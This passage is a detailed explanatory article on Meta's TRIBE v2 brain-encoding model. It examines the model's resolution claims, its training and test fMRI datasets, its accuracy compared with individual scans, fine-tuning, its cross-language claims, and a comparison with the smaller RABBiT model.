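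Most of the computing went into the embeddings. According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, extracting them took 24 hours on 128 of Nvidia's older V100 graphics processors, while training TRIBE v2 took another 24 hours on one. Because the three AI models are frozen, the researchers could compute the embeddings once, store them, and reuse them for every training run. These figures are identical to those in the paper on the first model, which used less film and sound, so they may be out of date.

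Running the finished model requires much less computing power. The toolkit's manual recommends a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and warns that an ordinary processor is very slow. The release is a single model, so users don't need to run an ensemble like the 1,000 models that won the Algonauts competition.

### Is the resolution really 70 times higher?

The paper's counts support a 29-fold increase in resolution, not the 70-fold increase over "similar models" that Meta advertised. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe the model as predicting responses in either the cortex or the deeper structures, and Meta's code has a separate training script for each. The published weights cover only the cortex, so the increase for the model people can download is about 20-fold (20,484 points against 1,000 parcels). To predict responses in the amygdala or the hippocampus, users need to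 train the subcortical version themselves or find someone else's weights. Fernandez, in *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)*, offers one such set, trained on recordings of people watching short video clips, but warns that the model's behaviour is specific to the people in that dataset.

Some of the locations are not brain tissue that could respond to a film. The standard map of the cortex includes the medial wall, a region on the inner side of each hemisphere that has no cortex. The eight "subcortical regions" include the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities.

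The number of locations also overstates how much independent detail the model can predict. To obtain the signal at each point on the cortex, the researchers sampled the scan within a radius of 3 millimetres, so neighbouring points can share some of the same data. At any given second, the model computes all 20,484 predictions from the same 1,152 signals, so every map it produces for the average brain is a mixture of at most 1,152 fixed patterns, plus a constant. The first TRIBE model had 3,072 signals for 1,000 parcels, so although TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20 times as many locations, it doesn't provide 20 times as much information. This may not be a serious limit, because activity in a real brain is also strongly correlated from place to place.

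The comparison with "similar models" also makes Meta's advance look larger than it was. The Algonauts competition required the first model to predict 1,000 parcels, and researchers had long fitted linear models to individual voxels. TRIBE v2 was new in predicting the whole cortex at this level of detail with one model shared between people. The finer map is still useful. Each parcel's value is an average, so the first model could not show activity confined to a small part of a parcel, as its creators acknowledged. With 20,484 points, a researcher can at least look for a small area that responds to faces.

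## Whose brain recordings was it trained and tested on?

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on 451.6 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on 666.1 hours from 695 others. All the recordings come from eight datasets that other research groups had already collected.

### How 25 people became 700

The number of volunteers whose recordings were used for training rose from 4 for the previous model to 25 for TRIBE v2. Meta's announcement probably started the confusion about this increase. Meta wrote that its previous model "was trained on" recordings of four individuals, and that for the new one "we leverage a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers". It is natural to read this as meaning that all of the more than 700 were used for training, but "leverage" can cover testing as well. The paper's abstract also uses "leveraging" for the full 720 people and doesn't mention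 the split between training and testing.

The Decoder and heise online then replaced "leverage" with "train". The error also appears in the manual from Brain Encoding Response Generator, which correctly gives 25 people in its paragraph on training data but gives 720 in its paragraph on performance.

The released model was trained only on scans from 25 people in four datasets, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, which lists each person and dataset. In one set of tests, the researchers adapted copies of the model to the 695 test volunteers, using up to an hour of scans from each, but Meta did not release those copies. Outside researchers can therefore use the four test datasets to check the released model on people whose scans were not used to train it.

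The 451.6 hours include scans that the researchers set aside to check the model's progress. In BoldMoments, one of the training datasets, these make up about 16 of the 62 hours. In datasets without a ready-made split, the researchers set aside a random tenth of the films or stories. So the model probably learned from about 400 hours or slightly less.

### The eight datasets

| Dataset | Role | People | Hours of scans | What they watched or heard | Scanner (tesla) |
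|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends* and four films | 3 |
| LeBel 2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | True stories told aloud | 3 |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | 1,102 three-second videos | 3 |
| Wen 2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent video clips | 3 |
| **All training data** | | **25** | **451.6** | | |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | An audiobook of *The Little Prince* | 3 |
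| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Short film clips | 7 |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | One of ten full-length films | 1.5 |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories | 3 |
| **All test data** | | **695** | **666.1** | | |

d'Ascoli and colleagues list the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database as a 3-tesla dataset, but *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain*, a study of the same recordings, gives the scanner as a 1.5-tesla Siemens Avanto. Tesla is the unit for the strength of the scanner's magnet, and a stronger magnet generally gives a clearer signal. If the 1.5-tesla figure is right, these scans are probably noisier than 3-tesla scans would be, which would lower the score that any model could reach on them.

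The paper also gives two figures for the number of Human Connectome Project participants, 176 in the table and 167 in the text. 176 is almost certainly correct, because the table lists 704 recordings, or four per person, and *Idiosyncratic patterns of interhemispheric connectivity in the face and scene networks* also reports 176 participants. The 167 is probably the result of swapping two digits. The text also says these participants watched "a full movie", but *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that they saw a series of clips, most of them between one and four and a half minutes long.

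The model learned from fewer hours of unique material than the scanning time suggests, because volunteers often saw the same clip several times. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* describes what appear to be the Wen recordings. The three volunteers watched 2.4 hours of video twice and another 40 minutes ten times, so they spent more than half of their time in the scanner on the same 40 minutes. Repetition helps to separate the brain's response from noise.

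The paper's total of 100.7 hours of training video has a similar problem. It includes 33.2 hours for BoldMoments, whose 1,102 three-second clips last only 55 minutes. Counting every showing to every volunteer gives about 33.2 hours. Without the repeats, the training videos last about 68 hours, including 64.5 hours of *Friends* and the four films from the Courtois project.

### Why train on few people and test on many?

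d'Ascoli and colleagues call the training datasets "deep", because they contain many hours per person (18 on average), and the test datasets "broad", because they contain many people but only about an hour from each. They chose deep datasets for training because earlier research had found that these produce better encoding models.

LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) explain in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* why long recordings are useful for studying language. Stories vary so much that a short recording covers only a small part of the possible meanings. If a volunteer hears about a hospital only once, a model has little chance of distinguishing the brain's response to hospitals from the effects of a passing thought or head movement. All eight volunteers listened to about six hours of stories, and three listened to another ten.

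Unlike training, testing needed recordings from many people, because the researchers wanted to compare the model's predictions with a reliable average of the group's responses. Averaging over the 176 people in the Human Connectome Project reduces random noise to about 8 per cent of its original size.

The Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database has 86 participants, but they didn't all watch the same film, so averaging their recordings removes less noise than that number suggests. To include a wide variety of films, Aliko, Huang and colleagues divided the participants between ten of them (*A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli*, 2020). Twenty people watched *500 Days of Summer* and 18 watched *Citizenfour*, but each of the other eight films had only six viewers. An average over six people still contains about 41 per cent of the original noise.

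Keeping 695 people out of training makes the test more convincing, but the model's prediction for an "average" person is then based on very few brains. The four Courtois volunteers account for 60 per cent of the training hours, and the three people who heard LeBel's extra stories bring that to about 70 per cent. People with more hours of scans had more influence on the average, unless the researchers gave the smaller datasets extra weight, which they don't mention doing.

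In the training data, only the four Courtois volunteers watched films with dialogue, so almost everything TRIBE v2 has learned about how the brain combines a speaking face, a voice and the meaning of the words comes from them.

Some of the test material is also similar to the training material. LeBel's volunteers listened mostly to stories from *The Moth*, an American storytelling podcast. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* notes that at least one story in Narratives comes from *The Moth Radio Hour*. A good score on that story would show that the model works for new listeners, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of speech.

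### Converting the scans to one format

The research groups had processed their scans in different ways. d'Ascoli and colleagues would have preferred to run all the raw data through fMRIPrep, a standard program that corrects for head movement and aligns each brain with a template, but some datasets were organised differently or lacked the necessary information. They therefore processed only the LeBel scans and used the other groups' processed data for the rest.

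Those versions were aligned with three different templates, or standard brains, so the same coordinates could refer to slightly different places. For each template, the researchers located the standard cortical surface and sampled the scans halfway between the inner and outer boundaries of the cortex. This gave every dataset the same 20,484 points.

Meta used a standard template of the cortex for everyone, although LeBel and colleagues had published a hand-corrected map of each volunteer's own cortex. This loses some anatomical detail, so a given point on the template may fall on slightly different areas in different people.

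The scanners also took readings at different intervals, from one second in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database to two seconds in LeBel's. To make the datasets compatible, the researchers converted all the recordings to one value per second by drawing a straight line between neighbouring readings. If a point in the brain has a value of 0.2 at second 10 and 0.6 at second 12, the converted recording has 0.4 at second 11. That value is an estimate, so the conversion adds no real detail to the slower recordings.

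The groups that collected the test datasets also cleaned their data differently, so differences in accuracy between the datasets may partly reflect the cleaning. For example, Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022), in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*, recorded several signals after each pulse of the scanner and used them to filter out noise from movement, breathing and the scanner itself.

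### Why slow drifts were a problem

A model can score considerably higher by predicting the slow drift in a scanner's signal, which has nothing to do with the film or story. If the drift accounted for a quarter of the variation in a recording, a model that predicted only the drift, but predicted it perfectly, would reach a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of 0.25). That is higher than TRIBE v2's best result against real group responses.

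To do this, the model needs some clue about how much of the recording has passed. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's long context window but don't identify the clue. It may be the text input, since Llama receives only a few words of context at the start of a story and more as the story goes on. The researchers noticed the problem especially in the Wen and LeBel datasets, where the drift inflated scores in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict.

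Removing the drift, a step called detrending, lowered the scores significantly, but d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that the lower scores better reflect how useful the model is in practice. Because of detrending, v2's scores are also not directly comparable with those from the Algonauts competition.

Detrending may not have removed all of the drift. Based on the released configuration, the software appears to subtract a straight line and apply no other filter against slow changes, so part of a drift that rises and then falls would remain. LeBel and colleagues filtered their own processed version more strictly, subtracting a curve fitted over a moving two-minute window, but Meta started from the raw scans. However, stricter filtering can also remove real brain responses that build up slowly, such as the response to growing suspense.

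### Who the volunteers were

The volunteers were mostly healthy young adults. At least 22 of the 25 people in the training data took part in studies in the United States or Canada. LeBel's eight volunteers in Texas were aged 21 to 34, and three were women. The ten BoldMoments volunteers had a mean age of 27, and six were women, according to *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*.

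The Courtois project scanned six people, and Meta used the four whose data were public. *A benchmark of individual auto-regressive models in a massive fMRI dataset* describes the six as three women and three men, all right-handed and aged 31 to 49. Three were native French speakers, one was a native English speaker and two were bilingual, so at least one of the four people who matter most to the model was a native French speaker. All six understood English well and watched English television.

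The test volunteers were more varied, though most of them were young too:

| Group | People | Women | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (London) | 86 | 42 | 26.8 |
| Le Petit Prince, English speakers | 49 | 30 | 21.3 |
| Le Petit Prince, Chinese speakers | 35 | 15 | 19.3 |
| Le Petit Prince, French speakers | 28 | 15 | 24.4 |
| Narratives, listeners to one of the stories | 45 | 33 | 23.3 |
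| Human Connectome Project, film viewers | 178 | 108 | 29.4 |

The study in the last row included two more people than Meta did. These viewers belonged to only 90 families, so many were related. Relatives' brains tend to resemble each other, so this group is less varied than 176 unrelated people would be.

The London group is the most diverse of those with detailed records. About half of its members were Black, Asian or from another ethnic minority, and Aliko and colleagues say the group roughly matched the city's census. It was less typical in education and age, as 65 per cent had a university degree and the oldest person was 58. The researchers accepted only right-handed native English speakers who were not taking medication and had no history of psychiatric or neurological illness.

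Such restrictions are common in brain imaging because they make scans easier to compare. But they mean the data contain no children and few, if any, old people, and largely leave out left-handed people and those with brain disorders. The recordings come mainly from North America and western Europe, apart from the 35 Chinese speakers, and all the speech in the training data is in English. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model represents a "static, adult brain state" and say they want to include development, illness and more of the world's population.

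Basic responses to sound and movement are probably similar in most healthy adults, while responses to a joke in *Friends* may depend on the viewer's age, language and culture. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report scores by age, sex or ethnicity, so it is unclear how much accuracy varies between groups, even among the people they tested.

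## How accurate is it, and does it beat a real scan?

TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average brain response better than a typical group member's scan does. The test is easier than it sounds because most of what a single scan records is noise. The average of a few dozen scans would probably beat the model by a wide margin.

### Accuracy on the training volunteers

The researchers first tested the model on the 25 people it had learned from, using films, clips and stories that they had kept out of training. As d'Ascoli and colleagues expected, the best-predicted areas depended on what people saw or heard:

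| Material | Datasets | Where predictions were best |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken stories | LeBel 2023 | Temporal cortex, which includes the auditory cortex |
| Video without speech | Wen 2017, BoldMoments | Visual cortex |
| *Friends* and films with dialogue | Courtois NeuroMod | Both, with scores above chance across most of the cortex |

The researchers also retrained the model on words, sound or pictures alone, using the Courtois recordings. Pictures gave the highest average score and words the lowest, but words gave the best predictions in the language areas and in large parts of the prefrontal cortex. Combining the inputs helped most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and the full model scored up to 50 per cent higher there than the best single-input version.

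"Above chance" is a modest standard. fMRI readings taken a second apart are very similar, so the researchers kept only one reading per minute for this test. They asked how often two unrelated random signals of the same length would correlate as strongly. With 400 readings, or nearly seven hours of scans, a correlation of about 0.1, which accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation, is enough to pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

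The scores for the training volunteers may also be slightly too high. The researchers stopped training when the score on the held-out recordings no longer improved, then reported accuracy on those same recordings. This favours a version of the model that happened to do well on them. The bias is probably small, and it does not apply to the four test datasets, which played no part in training.

### Why are the scores lower below the cortex?

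In the eight structures below the cortex, the model's correlation scores were a third to a half of those in the cortex, though still above chance in most structures. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the correlation, so the model explains a ninth to a quarter as much variation there as in the cortex.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain the difference. Noise is one likely cause, since deep structures lie farther from the scanner's receiving coils. The processing may add to the problem. Each cortical value draws on a ball of tissue with a radius of 3 millimetres, which smooths out some of the noise, while each value below the cortex comes from a single cube 2 millimetres wide. The task may matter too. The putamen and the pallidum help to control movement, and the volunteers were lying still.

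A noise ceiling for each structure would help separate these explanations. Meta's researchers estimated a ceiling for the first TRIBE model but report none for v2.

Words and sound helped to predict the signal in parts of the lateral ventricles, which are filled with fluid and should not respond to a film. Some of that signal may come from neighbouring tissue, and some from the rest of the body. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that heart rate and gaze can change at particular events in a film. If these changes are similar in every viewer, a model can learn to predict them, so a good score does not prove that the model is predicting neural activity.

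### How large is the lead over a linear model?

To find out what the transformer adds, the researchers built a linear baseline without one, called "Deep FIR". FIR stands for finite impulse response, a standard method that predicts the signal as a weighted sum of what was happening one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on.

Deep FIR starts from the same embeddings as TRIBE v2 and has three steps. A projection compresses the embeddings, a second step combines nine successive readings with a shift of five seconds, and an output layer turns the result into brain activity. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the matrices for these steps and *x* is the stimulus, the prediction is

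*ŷ* = *C*(*B*(*Ax*)) = (*CBA*)*x*

Three linear steps in a row are therefore equivalent to a single linear step. The "deep" in Deep FIR refers only to the number of steps, and the model has the same limits as any other linear model.

The comparison is fair in several ways. Both models learned from the same recordings, and the researchers gave the linear one up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly. They also tried training it on all participants together, which improved it. TRIBE v2 still scored higher in every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant (*q* < 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests).

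The size of the lead is less clear. In the abstract, d'Ascoli and colleagues claim "several-fold improvements in accuracy". The only such figure in their text, two- to four-fold, comes from a separate comparison of a fine-tuned TRIBE v2 with a linear model trained from scratch on at most an hour of one person's scans. For the main comparison, they plot the scores and state only the result of the significance test.

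That test measures how consistent a lead is, not how large it is. If TRIBE v2 led by an average of only 0.02 across 25 people, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between people, the test would still give a probability below 1 in 10,000. The first TRIBE model gives a rough idea of the real size, since its score fell from 0.31 to 0.23 without the transformer.

The researchers conclude that the result shows the advantage of deep nonlinear methods, but the two models also differ in how much of the film they can use. The linear baseline's nine readings, taken once per second, cover nine seconds, while the transformer can use 100 seconds. In the Algonauts competition, MedARC's linear model averaged its inputs over about 67 seconds and came close to TRIBE. Testing a linear baseline with an equally long window would show how much of v2's lead comes from nonlinearity.

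Ridge regression would be another useful comparison. It is the usual way to fit a linear model to one person's scans, and it penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva call it a strong baseline when there is enough data per person, as there is for the Courtois volunteers.

### Does more data keep helping?

The researchers also trained TRIBE v2 on different amounts of the Courtois recordings. Its score rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours per person, and it had not reached a plateau. As a formula,

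score = *a* + *b* × log₂(hours)

where *b* is the gain from each doubling of the data. Going from 10 hours to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40, so each additional hour helps less than the one before. On an ordinary axis such a curve appears to flatten, which may be why Scotti and Tripathy thought that the first model's curve was levelling off.

The Courtois recordings total about 67 hours per person. If the trend continued, the next gain of size *b* would require another 67 hours of scanning per volunteer, and the one after that another 134. The trend must eventually end, because noise in the recordings limits the score.

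d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that TRIBE v2 is well placed to benefit as public collections of brain scans grow. Their evidence is about something narrower, namely more hours from the same four people watching mostly the same series. Public collections also grow by adding new people, scanners and types of material, and it is less clear how much that helps. When Moussa and Toneva added about 63 hours of LeBel's story recordings to the *Friends* recordings for their own model, its average score on four unfamiliar stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. Their model is much smaller than TRIBE v2, so the result may not carry over. But Meta's researchers do not report how v2's accuracy changes with the number of datasets or people, which would be the more relevant test.

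### What did the researchers compare with a real scan?

For the 695 people in the test datasets, the researchers computed two correlations:

- The first is between the model's prediction and the average response of the group. They call it *R*_group.
- The second is between one person's scan and the average response of everyone else in the group.

The second correlation, leave-one-out intersubject correlation, is a standard measure of how typical a person's response is. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) describes the general idea as using one person's brain activity to model another's.

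In all four test datasets, the model's prediction correlated more strongly with the group average than most individual scans did. The gap was largest in the Human Connectome Project dataset, where the researchers report an *R*_group near 0.4, twice the median person's correlation, which implies a median of about 0.2.

The Decoder overstated the result in its summary, writing that the model often did better than "any single person's scan". The article itself correctly says "most" rather than "any".

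Moussa and Toneva provide some outside support for the model's scores in this comparison. They ran the released version on several stories from Narratives, and its whole-brain correlations with the group average fell within the range that Meta's researchers had reported.

### Why is a single scan so easy to beat?

The model's prediction can easily correlate better with the group average than a scan does, even though it contains only part of the response that viewers share. A scan contains all of that response, but it also contains a great deal of noise, and the prediction has no random noise.

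A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that at one point in the brain, the response of person *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *s* + *e*ᵢ

where *s* is the signal that everyone shares and *e*ᵢ is noise that is unrelated from one person to the next. Maier and colleagues start from the same equation. As an illustration, let the signal have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 24, and let the group have 176 people. These are not measured values. They give a typical person a correlation close to the real median in the Human Connectome Project.

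One scan then has a total variance of 25, of which the signal makes up 4 per cent. Averaging the other 175 scans leaves the signal intact and shrinks the noise variance to 24/175, or 0.137. The scan and the average have only the signal in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

*r* = 1 / √(25 × 1.137) ≈ 0.19

Now take a noise-free prediction whose correlation with the shared signal is *c*. The average of all 176 people has a variance of 1 + 24/176, or 1.136, so

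*R*_group = *c* / √1.136 ≈ 0.94*c*

If *R*_group is 0.40, then *c* is about 0.43 and *c*² is about 0.18. In that case, the prediction captures only about 18 per cent of the shared signal's variance, though it still scores twice as high as a typical scan.

By the same equation, the signal makes up *k*/(*k* + 24) of the variance in an average of *k* people's scans. This reaches 18 per cent when *k* is a little over 5, so the prediction is about as good as the average of five people's scans.

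A noise-free prediction needs to capture only a little over 4 per cent of the signal's variance to beat one scan, because signal makes up only that share of the scan's variance. Noisier scans are easier for a model to beat.

Moussa and Toneva report that, in the primary auditory cortex, their own model's predictions correlated with the group average at about 0.55, compared with a leave-one-out correlation of 0.27. They warn that the leave-one-out correlation is not a strict ceiling for the model's score.

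The leave-one-out correlation can serve as a ceiling for a different task, predicting one person's scan. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the average of the other listeners as a stand-in for the best model that works across people. TRIBE v2 looks much weaker by that standard. In the illustration that makes the model look twice as good as one person, the model's prediction correlates with a person's scan at about 0.09 (0.43 × 0.2), roughly half the 0.19 for the average of the other 175 people.

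### Why the size of the group matters

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because an average over fewer people contains more noise. The next table keeps the signal and noise from the illustration and changes only the size of the group. The third column is for a prediction that always captures 18 per cent of the shared signal's variance:

| People in the average | One person against the rest | Prediction with 18 per cent | Perfect prediction |
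|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (most films in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 20 (*500 Days of Summer*) | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 49 (*The Little Prince* in English) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 176 (Human Connectome Project) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The same prediction scores 0.19 against six people and 0.40 against 176, and the gap between the prediction and a typical person widens from 0.11 to 0.21. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the large gap in the Human Connectome Project to its clearer recordings and many repetitions of each clip. The calculation supports the explanation about repetitions, so at least part of the gap reflects a better target rather than better predictions.

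The last column is the noise ceiling for a group average. Dividing by this ceiling removes the effect of group size, since 0.19/0.45 and 0.40/0.94 are both about 0.43. Real datasets would need their own ceilings because their scanners and methods differ.

With small groups, the average must also leave out the person being compared with it. In a group of six, a scan that correlates at 0.08 with the average of the other five would correlate at 0.45 with an average that included it, because it would partly be correlating with itself. The paper's main text mentions only "the group response", but a figure caption specifies the rest of the group, which is the right comparison.

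### What does the simple model ignore?

The calculation treats everything that viewers do not share as noise. Some of it consists of stable differences between people. One viewer's face-responsive area may be a few millimetres from another's, and a fan of *Friends* may respond differently from someone who finds the series dull. These responses would recur if the same person watched again. A fuller equation is

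*y*ᵢ = *s* + *d*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the part of the response that is particular to person *i*.

If these differences are unrelated from person to person, they average out just as noise does, and the figures of 18 per cent and five scans stay the same. But an individual scan is then more useful, because it contains information about that person that no average can supply. Suppose that 4 of the 24 units of "noise" in one person's scan are really stable differences. A perfect model of the average brain would still correlate with that scan at only 0.20, but a perfect model of that person would reach √(5/25), or 0.45.

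Researchers cannot separate *d*ᵢ from *e*ᵢ if each person sees a film only once. Maier and colleagues studied this with simulated data and with scans of 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. When people differ, the usual methods underestimate the noise ceiling, which makes a model look closer to the limit than it is. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling.

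Stable differences between people probably matter more in some brain areas than in others. Moussa and Toneva found that leaving a person out of the group average hardly changed that person's correlation with the average in early auditory areas, but lowered it substantially in the frontal and parietal language areas. They take this drop as a sign of individual responses. Noise alone would also cause such a drop, as the example with six people shows, so the finding is only suggestive.

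The illustration also describes a single point in the brain, while the real 0.4 is an average over many points. The share of signal is probably much higher in the visual and auditory cortex than in the frontal lobe, so a prediction could be worth many scans in one area and less than one in another.

### Can the model replace scans?

Judging by the comparison with individual scans, a prediction from TRIBE v2 is probably better than scanning one person, and perhaps as good as scanning five, for a rough idea of how an average viewer responds to a new clip. It is also far cheaper. This makes the model useful for planning, such as choosing the ten clips out of a thousand most likely to produce a strong response in the auditory cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves propose using it to pilot studies and screen designs in advance. The comparison does not justify Meta's suggestion that researchers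 could test theories without human subjects.

It does not show that the model can replace a whole study. In the illustration, the average of 20 scans captures 20/44, or 45 per cent, of the shared signal's variance, compared with the model's 18 per cent. A direct test would split the 176 people in the Human Connectome Project in half and use the average of one half to predict the other. With the illustrative numbers, the real scans would score 0.79 and the model 0.38. Meta's researchers do not report such a test, although their data would allow it.

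Brain scans and TRIBE v2 also have different kinds of errors. Scanning more people reduces the random noise in the average, but running TRIBE v2 again gives the same prediction with the same errors. This is a reason to be careful with the suggestion by d'Ascoli and colleagues that the model could increase the statistical power of existing datasets. Adding 100 copies of a prediction to a study of ten people would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

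The released model also can't replace a particular person's scan, because it predicts only an average. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) reports that the model gave identical predictions for all four Courtois volunteers. A doctor who wants to know how one patient's brain responds, or a scientist who studies why two viewers respond differently to the same scene, still needs to scan those people.

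## Does it work for new people and new languages?

TRIBE v2 predicts the average response of new groups well, and it predicts a new individual's responses better after further training on that person's scans. There is little evidence that it works in new languages. For English speech, a much smaller model, RABBiT, predicts new listeners' responses more accurately than TRIBE v2.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

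Meta announced that TRIBE v2 makes zero-shot predictions for "new subjects". This could mean that the model predicts the average response of people it has never learned from, or that it predicts how one particular new person responds. The tests on 695 volunteers support the claim about averages. The released model predicts only the average, so modelling one person requires scans of that person.

Outside researchers have used the average prediction even for work on individuals. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) describes generating synthetic scans for decoders that reconstruct images from brain activity. These scans show a population-level response and are not adapted to the target person.

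### Fine-tuning on one person's scans

To model individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model for a single pass on half of each test volunteer's recordings, at most an hour. Judging by the size of the datasets, this was about 56 minutes per person in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, 48 in Le Petit Prince, 30 in the Human Connectome Project and 14 in Narratives.

Fine-tuning raised the individual scores in all four datasets (*q* < 0.0001). The fine-tuned model also scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person. d'Ascoli and colleagues plot these scores before and after fine-tuning but don't give the values, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning helped.

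The two- to four-fold figure isn't enough to answer that question. If the linear model scored 0.05 for some person, and TRIBE v2 scored 0.12 before fine-tuning and 0.15 afterwards, the fine-tuned model would score three times as high as the linear one. But most of its lead would come from what it had already learned from other people. A linear model trained on so little data is also easy to beat. In tests by Moussa and Toneva, linear models trained on five minutes of a person's scans did worse than a prediction made without any of that person's scans.

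It is also unclear whether the model learned much about individuals. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so the model can adapt to anything that distinguishes the new study from the training data, such as the scanner or the narrator's voice. This would raise everyone's score without capturing personal differences. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report testing this by predicting each person's scans with another person's output layer. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would have little to do with the individual.

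### Keeping the new output layers small

Each new person needs an output layer, which at full size has 23.6 million weights. For the 321 people in Narratives, that comes to 7.6 billion weights. At four bytes each, they would take about 30 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the processor Meta used for training.

d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore split the layer in two. They started from the average person's layer, *L*, and approximated it by a product of smaller matrices:

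*L* ≈ *U*(*SV*ᵀ)

The researchers used a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ranked by how much they contribute, and kept the top 128. The matrix *SV*ᵀ reduces the transformer's 1,152 signals to 128 and is the same for everyone. *U* turns those 128 signals into activity at 20,484 points, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of it for each person.

A personal layer then has 128 × 20,484 weights, or 2.6 million, a ninth of the original number. All 321 layers for Narratives take up about 3.4 gigabytes. But each person's predicted activity is then a mixture of 128 patterns rather than 1,152. The patterns can change during fine-tuning, so the model can still learn that an area lies in a slightly different place in one person's brain.

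### Does it work in languages other than English?

In its announcement, Meta also promised zero-shot predictions for new languages, and Neuroscience News listed "unseen languages" among its key facts. The paper's abstract claims accurate predictions for new stimuli, tasks and subjects but does not mention languages.

The relevant test dataset is Le Petit Prince, for which Li and colleagues scanned 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers as they listened to the book in their native language. The TRIBE v2 paper does not say which of these groups Meta used, but it lists 112 people and 4.8 hours of audio, which match the totals for all three groups and their audiobooks (94, 99 and 97 minutes). So Meta probably tested the model on French and Chinese, although all the speech in its training data was English.

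However, neither the paper nor the model's Hugging Face page gives a score for each language, so the model could predict poorly for some languages without the combined score showing it. If the model scored 0.20 for the English speakers and only 0.08 for everyone else, its average over the 112 listeners would still be 0.13.

The auditory cortex responds to loudness and pitch in any language, so a model can predict part of a French listener's response without representing what the words mean. A good score for French could therefore come partly from sound alone. To predict the rest of the response, TRIBE v2 depends on its frozen language and speech models. If Llama represents "renard" and "fox" by similar numbers, what TRIBE v2 learned from English could carry over to French. Scores in the language areas beyond the auditory cortex would show whether it does carry over.

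The closest thing to a published result comes from the first TRIBE model, which scored 0.23 on the French children's programme *Passe-Partout*, slightly above its average for unfamiliar films. But the programme has pictures as well as speech, and the model had been trained on scans from the same four viewers. Meta's simulated language experiments with v2 don't show how well it handles French, because d'Ascoli and colleagues translated the French test sentences into English first.

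*Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* analysed the same recordings separately by language, and its average English, French and Chinese brain responses are public. Outside researchers could settle the question fairly easily by running TRIBE v2 on the three audiobooks and comparing its predictions with those responses.

Any comparison of scores between languages would have to allow for the different group sizes. With the signal and noise assumed in the previous section's illustration, equally good predictions would score 0.35 for the 49 English speakers, 0.33 for the 35 Chinese speakers and 0.31 for the 28 French speakers. A much larger gap would suggest that the model is worse in the other languages, although the French group's somewhat different scanner settings could also contribute.

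### A smaller model that does better on speech

Moussa and Toneva, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, built *RABBiT* to predict responses to speech from sound alone. It learned from the soundtrack of *Friends* and the scans of six Courtois volunteers. A speech model, wav2vec 2.0, first turns the sound into embeddings. A small transformer then selects what is relevant to each of 30 brain regions, and an output stage predicts the activity at each point in the region:

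*ŷ* = π(*z*)Φ + ρ(*z*)Δₛ

Here *z* is the region's summary of the recent speech. Φ contains 100 activity patterns that all listeners share, and Δₛ contains 15 patterns for person *s*. The functions π and ρ determine how strongly each pattern appears at a given moment. For a new listener, the model replaces Δₛ with the average over the six volunteers.

The formula does not separate shared and personal patterns cleanly. When Moussa and Toneva removed the averaged personal part, only about half of the predictable signal remained. The part of the model meant for individual differences therefore also captures much of what new listeners have in common with the six volunteers.

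Moussa and Toneva tested RABBiT on seven stories from Narratives and on the English version of *The Little Prince*. They report 324 unseen participants, but according to the appendix, this counts each pairing of a person with a story. Anyone who heard two stories would count twice, so the number of different people may be lower.

RABBiT predicted the group response better than TRIBE v2 in the language regions overall, with the largest gains in the auditory cortex and the temporal lobe. The two models did about equally well in two frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, which lie on the inner side of the brain. Moussa and Toneva give the size of the lead for two recordings:

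| Recording | RABBiT's lead in correlation | Lead if the timing shifts by one scanner reading |
|---|---|---|
| One story from Narratives | 0.100 | 0.095 to 0.097 |
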